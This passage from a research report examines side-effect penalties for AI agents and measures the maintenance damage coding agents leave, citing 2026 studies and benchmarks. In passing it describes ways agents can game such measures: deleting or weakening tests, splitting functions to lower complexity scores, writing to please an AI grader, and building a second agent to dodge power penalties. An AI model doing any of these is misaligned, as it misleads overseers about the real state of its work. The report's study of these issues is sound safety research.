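Krakovna and colleagues already noted a problem with idle baselines in their first paper. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving it would not be penalized for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A pump that keeps a cellar dry is a similar case. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues describe this as an open problem for any task that needs continuous control. For much industrial equipment, the maintenance manual already describes a reasonable default.

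In some environments, small actions also have large effects. If any movement changes next month's weather, every action leads far from the baseline, and the agent does nothing unless the penalty's weight is tiny. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of comparing two specific futures. The pump's wear charge already does this, since it uses the probability of wear rather than the result of one simulated week.

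### Setting the weight automatically

Turner and colleagues' *SafeLife* agent stopped moving when the penalty's weight was too high. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take the agent straight from inaction to harm. In the pump example, the agent runs the pump gently at weights between about 0.53 and 4. A designer who starts at 5 and cuts the weight tenfold, to 0.5, skips that range, and the pump goes from idle to running hard.

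Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. At step *t*, the agent takes the action with the highest

*U*(*s*, *a*) − λₜ Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|.

*U* is the agent's own score for the action and *a*₀ is a baseline action. The *q*ᵢ replace AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple checks. Somebody then measures the loss ℓₜ, between 0 and 1, and the weight changes to

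λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where α is the average loss the designer will accept and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a full loss raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so one loss in 20 steps keeps it level.

They prove that the average loss over the first *t* + 1 steps is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / (*t* + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The proof is short. Above λ̄ there are no losses, so the weight can never rise past λ̄ + η. But the total rise in the weight is η times the excess of losses over the target, so that excess has a limit too. If λ̄ is 2 and λ₀ is 0, the bound is 0.26 after 100 steps and 0.071 after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. In tests on coding agents and text-based games, the actual rates stayed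 close to the targets.

The guarantee depends on the baseline action never causing a loss. If the baseline is doing nothing, a machine that rusts breaks this assumption. Each week without grease registers as a loss, which raises the weight, so the penalty pushes the agent harder toward doing nothing and causes the next loss. The remedy is again to use good maintenance as the baseline. Overman and Bayati allow this in their definitions and concede that choosing a baseline can be hard.

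The method also requires the designer to choose α instead of λ. Suppose a loss means that the pump became worn this week, and the owner overhauls it promptly. Gentle running causes losses less often than a target of 0.10, so the weight falls until the agent behaves as it did under a limit of 0.10. The owner then earns 6.33 a week instead of 7.5. Calibration suits a designer who knows what rate of damage is acceptable but not what the damage costs. Overman and Bayati add that it controls a long-run average and is less suited to rare catastrophes. This matters for an irreplaceable pump, which can fail only once.

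### Whose options?

Relative reachability, AUP and future tasks all measure what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes the last two for this. The problem matters for equipment because an agent that knows how to get water from a damaged pump may lose few options of its own, while the owner's staff can no longer run the pump at all.

Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can also avoid the penalty for gaining power by building a second agent, whose abilities don't count as its own. It can't avoid the penalty for losing abilities this way, and that is the part that protects equipment.

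Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's options instead. For each goal *g* that a person might have, *C*(*g*) is the discounted probability that the person attains it, given how people actually behave. The person's power is

log₂ Σ_*g* *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where ζ is above 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has a power of 3, and losing half of them lowers it to 2. The AI system tries to raise people's power over the long run, so a repair that gives the owner more options earns credit. So far the proposal is theoretical, and it still counts possible goals without pricing them.

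Evidence from language-model agents is only beginning to appear. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favors for one team at the expense of an absent one. In cases designed to tempt the agents, a side-effect penalty cut the share of favors that were harmful from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also cut the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Automatic checks that reported errors downstream seemed to let agents keep helping in safer ways.

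A direct penalty does better where a designer can write down the forbidden steps. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as verifying a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that was just refused. Agents rewarded only for results completed the tasks but broke the rules. Penalizing each violation brought violations close to zero and kept the success rate high. A ban on running a worn pump hard is such a rule, if the pump has a gauge the agent can't alter.

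## Can the method price damage to a codebase?

A codebase has no set repair price, unlike a pump, whose owner can look up the price of an overhaul. A codebase's capacity is the future work that people or agents can still do on it, and it has no standard unit. Code that is hard to change can run just as well as code that is easy to change. Coding agents increasingly maintain the same software through many changes, so a designer who wants to penalize them for damage first needs a way to measure it.

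Software engineers call this damage technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. It is the extra cost that one change adds to later changes. If a rushed fix means that each new feature takes three days instead of two, the debt is one day per feature. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separate two sources of this cost. Code debt makes the code itself harder to build on, for example because it has unnecessary dependencies. An inherited test failure is a test from an earlier task that the code already fails when the next task begins. (A test is a small program that checks one piece of the software's behavior.)

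### The same task on two versions of the code

An agent may fail a later task because it inherited bad code or because the task is hard. To tell these apart, researchers give the same agent the same later task on two versions of the code. Developers made the earlier changes in one version, and an agent made them in the other. Let *Y*_agent be 1 if the agent solves the later task on the agent-written version and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y*_dev be the same for the developers' version. The effect of inheriting the agent's work is

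Δ = E[*Y*_agent − *Y*_dev].

If the agent solves 60 of 100 tasks on the developers' code and 54 on the agent's, Δ is −6 percentage points. This is close to a relative value, because it compares what the same system allows later in two different conditions. But it covers only the next task or two, and it is a success rate rather than a sum of money.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, published in June, built a framework called CodeThread that makes such pairs out of existing benchmarks. Each benchmark task contains a real bug report or feature request, the code as it stood at the time, and tests for the solution. CodeThread works in three steps:

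1. Delete the bodies of the functions concerned and ask an agent to write them again.
2. Keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the requested change.
3. Ask the same model to make the requested change, once on its own version and once on the human original.

Patel and colleagues tested four models, which newer ones have since overtaken. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the success rate was on agent-written code:

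| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The exceptions are weak evidence. FeatBench had only 16 tasks that all four models could attempt, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there represents one task. Each gap of 3.1 points on the Multilingual benchmark also appears to represent one task. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench is weak evidence too, since it represents only two tasks.

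The full results are more convincing than any one cell. The two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and the human version succeeded in 64.3 percent of them. Patel and colleagues ran each condition once and give no margin of error for the gaps between versions, but a split of roughly 292 to 162 is unlikely to be luck. Over all the pairs, the average loss was about 5 points. Averaged over the models, the loss was 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

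### Complexity doesn't explain the gap

If a standard measure of code quality predicted these losses, a designer could base a penalty on it. Patel and colleagues tested four measures, which count the paths through a function, its nesting, its vocabulary of symbols and its length. They checked whether differences in these measures predicted which version would succeed when only one did. For the inherited code, the odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect (the range for the number of paths is 0.53 to 1.61), but they don't justify a penalty.

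Subtler differences in how the agent's version handled bad input or errors did matter. For example, it sometimes filled in a default value where the human code would have stopped with an error. When the two versions differed in this kind of handling, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high. The existing tests had not caught these differences, since every agent version had passed them. Another AI model labeled the differences, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 48 on whether a difference of this kind was present.

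Even this explains only part of the loss. Patel and colleagues looked at 262 cases in which the agent's version behaved or worked differently from the original and only the human version led to success. The difference remained after the second change in 86 percent of these cases, but the AI judge could trace the failure to it in only 21 percent. Agents also failed more often when they made larger edits to the agent-written version than to the human one. Edit size doesn't help in setting a charge, because when the first task ends, nobody knows how large the second edit will be.

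### When the inherited code passes its tests

Pan and colleagues reached a more reassuring result in October. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent does each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Five coding systems, each running on two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

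Agents' solve rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked on their own code, with a 95 percent interval of 4.1 to 7.2. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both versions start from identical code, the own-code version scored 1.8 points higher, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the losses.

Pan and colleagues then counted a task as solved only if all the tests from earlier tasks also passed, and split the pairs by the state of the agent's code when the task began:

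| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | Solved on developers' code | Solved on agent's own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |

Almost all the loss is in the middle row. Part of this loss follows from the definition, because an inherited failure counts against the next task unless the agent repairs it. But inherited failures also hinder new work. Agents in that group solved the new task 7.6 points less often, even when the earlier tests were not counted. When the inherited code passed every test, agents had no measurable disadvantage. The difference was +2.7 points (interval −0.5 to +6.1), excluding tasks that the earlier changes had already solved.

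Many inherited failures are unfinished work, not damage. Agents passed the first task's tests only about 43 percent of the time, so most second tasks had to start from code that failed those tests. In 28 percent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had made no valid change in the previous task. A reward for finishing the present task already discourages leaving work unfinished.

Agents also often did real damage. On the developers' code, where every earlier test passed at the start, agents solved about 46 percent of later tasks, but only 34 percent without breaking an earlier test. So about a quarter of their successful changes broke something that had worked. The agents couldn't see the tests, so this figure is probably higher than it would be in a project where agents can run the old tests before they finish.

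### Why the two studies disagree

Inherited broken code can't explain why the studies differ, because CodeThread rejects any version that fails an existing test. All its pairs therefore belong in the bottom row of the table, where Pan and colleagues found no loss. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because an average loss of 5 points lies outside their interval.

CodeThread makes the agent rewrite the functions that the next task concerns, whereas in SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier ones, and the typical change is 17 lines in one file. CodeThread found its largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where changes span five files on average. Debt may therefore show up only when an agent has to make a substantial change to code that another agent wrote.

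One of Pan and colleagues' results suggests the opposite. When an agent's earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed, the next task was more likely to succeed on the agent's code alone, and it used 14 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). They call this analysis exploratory, and the finding about success is based on 53 cases.

CodeThread may also be somewhat biased toward human code. It discards agent versions that happen to solve the next task already, which would have counted in the agents' favor. Its benchmarks are well known, so the models may have seen the human code and its eventual fix during training, and a remembered fix would fit the human version better. Pan and colleagues face the same risk, but if it had much effect on their results, the bottom row should have shown a disadvantage for agent code.

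Finally, CodeThread used GPT-5 and its contemporaries, while SWE-Maintain used the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and a recent DeepSeek model. Newer agents may write cleaner code or cope better with messy code.

Running the newer models through CodeThread several times per task, on private code that no model has seen, could settle the question. If the gap disappears, the older models or their memory of public code caused it. If it remains, the next step would be to divide SWE-Maintain's later tasks by size and by how much agent-written code they have to change. If the loss appeared only in large changes, passing tests would be a good guide to a codebase's condition only for small changes.

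In individual cases, code can pass its tests and still carry debt. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer had defined a replacement for an outdated command once, for the whole file, while the agent changed only the existing uses of the command. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code relied on the developer's definition, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

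### What happens over longer sequences

Two other benchmarks follow agents for longer and show that the agents run into trouble over time. Neither benchmark repeats the later tasks on human-written code, so the results can't separate the effect of bad inherited code from that of harder tasks.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing programs from scratch and then extending them as the requirements grew. No agent fully completed any of the 36 problems, which have 196 stages in total. The best agent, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of stages, or 28.1 percent if tests from earlier stages are excluded. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current models may do better.

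Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. A function's weight is

(number of paths through it) × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the combined weight of functions with more than 10 paths, divided by the weight of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 200/400 = 0.5. Erosion rose over the course of 77 percent of the agents' attempts, compared with 53 percent of the histories of 473 human-run projects. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from start to finish.

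In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents update a real project from an old version toward a newer one in up to 20 rounds. Each of the 100 tasks spans an average of 71 recorded changes over 233 days. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another edits the code. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. But the rules barred both agents from running tests, so an agent that checks its own work should break fewer.

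Chen and colleagues score each round by what fraction of the gap to the newer version the agent has closed, with a negative score if fewer tests pass than at the start. They then average the scores, giving round *i* a weight of γ^*i*. γ is at least 1, unlike a discount factor, so later rounds can count for more. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in all three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Both average 0.6 when γ is 1, but the improving agent gets 0.77 when γ is 2. This kind of score corrects for short-sightedness, but it can't be used to evaluate the first change until the whole sequence is complete.

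### A reward that subtracts for broken tests

Designers mostly reward coding agents for passing the current task's tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommends test results as the main reward for resolving reported issues whenever tests are available. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish a careful fix from a crude one.

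Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVE*, published in October, go a step further and charge for earlier tests that the agent breaks. Their tasks combine two to eight related changes from a project's history, some of which depend on others. The reward is

*R* = 0.15 × (share of new tests passed) + 0.5 × (graph credit) + 0.25 × (1 if the whole task is solved) − 0.1 × (regressions).

Regressions are failures of tests that passed before. Graph credit limits the credit for each part of the task to the credit for the parts it depends on. If an agent passes 4 of 6 tests for a shared module and 5 of 6 for a feature that uses it, the feature gets only 4/6. This stops an agent from earning most of the reward by building features on modules it never finished.

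Li and colleagues trained two open models, with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, on 3,200 tasks and tested them on 300 others. Before this stage, the smaller model solved 9.0 percent of the test tasks. Training with different rewards gave these results:

| Reward | Tasks solved by the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Whole task solved or not | 9.7% |
| Share of new tests passed | 10.7% |
| WEAVE reward without the charge for regressions | 12.4% |
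| Full WEAVE reward | 12.7% |

The larger model improved by 4.3 points with the full reward. The penalty barely affected how many tasks the smaller model solved, but it reduced the regression rate from 4.7 to 1.8 percent, a good result for a term with such a small weight. However, the reward for new tests alone also kept the regression rate below 2.3 percent without a penalty. The penalty seems to offset a side effect of the other WEAVE terms, so other rewards may not need it.

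Li and colleagues chose the weights by trying different values, not by estimating the harm a broken test does, and the resulting trade-off is odd. A typical test task has about 19 new tests and 142 old ones. If the regression term is the share of old tests broken, breaking one lowers the reward by 0.0007, while passing one more new test adds at least 0.008. An agent that can't finish the task would gain by breaking ten old tests to pass one new one. Only an agent close to a complete solution has a strong reason to avoid this, because any regression loses it the 0.25 reward for solving the whole task.

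The penalty also stops at the end of the task. Every task starts from code that passes its earlier tests, so the agent never inherits a failing test and gets no reward for repairing one. A potential function that falls by a fixed amount for each failing earlier test would cover both cases.

### Three possible charges

A designer could charge for a code metric, for earlier tests that now fail, or for lower success on later tasks.

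| Charge | Cost | Delay | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code metric | Seconds of computing | None | Easy |
| Failed earlier tests | A run of the old tests | None, for behavior the tests cover | Harder, if the agent can't alter the tests |
| Success on later tasks | Hundreds of agent runs | Long, unless the designer has later tasks ready | Hardest, if the agent can't predict the tasks |

**Code metrics** are easy to compute but a poor basis for a charge. An agent can remove a 12-path function from the erosion score by splitting it into two functions with 6 or 7 paths each, even if this doesn't make the program easier to change. The score can also improve greatly without more tests passing. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which every test passed fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Erosion also fell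 sharply for two other models, and their share of fully passing stages did not rise.

Different metrics can even give opposite results. In *SWE-CI*, 15 of 20 models beat human code on Pylint, a tool that checks style and conventions, but all 20 did worse than human code on a maintainability index. The Cursor study described at the start of the report found that rising complexity was associated with slower work later, so metrics may still be useful for monitoring a whole project. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to compare agents' fixes with developers' on 110 such metrics, which should show how the code differs but not how much the differences cost.

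An AI grader might judge quality better than a formula. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes one that inspects competing solutions, runs checks on them, and ranks those that pass the tests. Compared with a pass-or-fail reward, this grader raised pass rates late in training and reduced the number of steps agents took. Neither result shows that the higher-ranked code is easier to change later, and an agent could learn to write whatever the grader ranks highly.

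The charge for **failed earlier tests** has the best evidence behind it, since Pan and colleagues found nearly all the loss where earlier tests failed. The designer can also calculate it as soon as the agent finishes. An agent could game it by deleting or weakening the tests, so the designer should run them from a copy that the agent can't change. As with any condition index, damage can still move to whatever the tests leave out, such as the error handling that caused trouble in CodeThread.

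**Success on later tasks** comes closest to what the owner cares about, but it is expensive to measure. In CodeThread, the two versions of the code led to different outcomes in about 18 percent of pairs. At that rate, a 5-point gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 280 pairs, or 560 agent runs. GPT 5.5 cost $1.51 per stage in SlopCodeBench, so a reliable comparison for one change would cost roughly $850. Li and colleagues' training used 51,200 attempts per model, and evaluating each one this way would take more than 28 million extra runs.

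An agent could also prepare for the later tasks if the designer kept using the same ones. Drawing them at random from a hidden set would prevent this, much as the future-task penalty does for a robot.

### Setting the price of a failed test

Measuring success on later tasks takes more work than charging for failures left in the code, but it can set the size of that charge. Suppose an owner values a completed task at 100 and expects ten more tasks on the codebase. In Pan and colleagues' results, starting from code with inherited failures lowered success on the next task by 7.6 points. That loss is worth 7.6 per task, or 76 over all ten if nobody repairs the code. If an engineer could repair it at once for 40, the charge should be 40, just as the charge for taking the pump from good to worn is 50, the cost of an overhaul. The owner should add any value users lose to the broken behavior in the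 meantime.

This is the same kind of price as the pump's, but much rougher. The 7.6 points is an average over code with one failed test and code with many, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single failed test. It also compares whole histories, and code that fails its tests may be worse in other ways. Pan and colleagues followed each codebase for only three tasks, so the figure of 76 for the loss over ten is a guess. The gap grew between the second and third tasks, which suggests that this figure may be too low.

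The price also depends on who will do the later work. Both paired studies used agents for the later tasks, and Patel and colleagues left out human developers because recruiting enough of them was impractical. An agent may cope with repetitive code that a person finds exhausting, or make mistakes over a missing convention that a person would notice. An owner whose staff will take over the code therefore needs a different price from one who will keep using agents, and neither study gives a figure for human developers.
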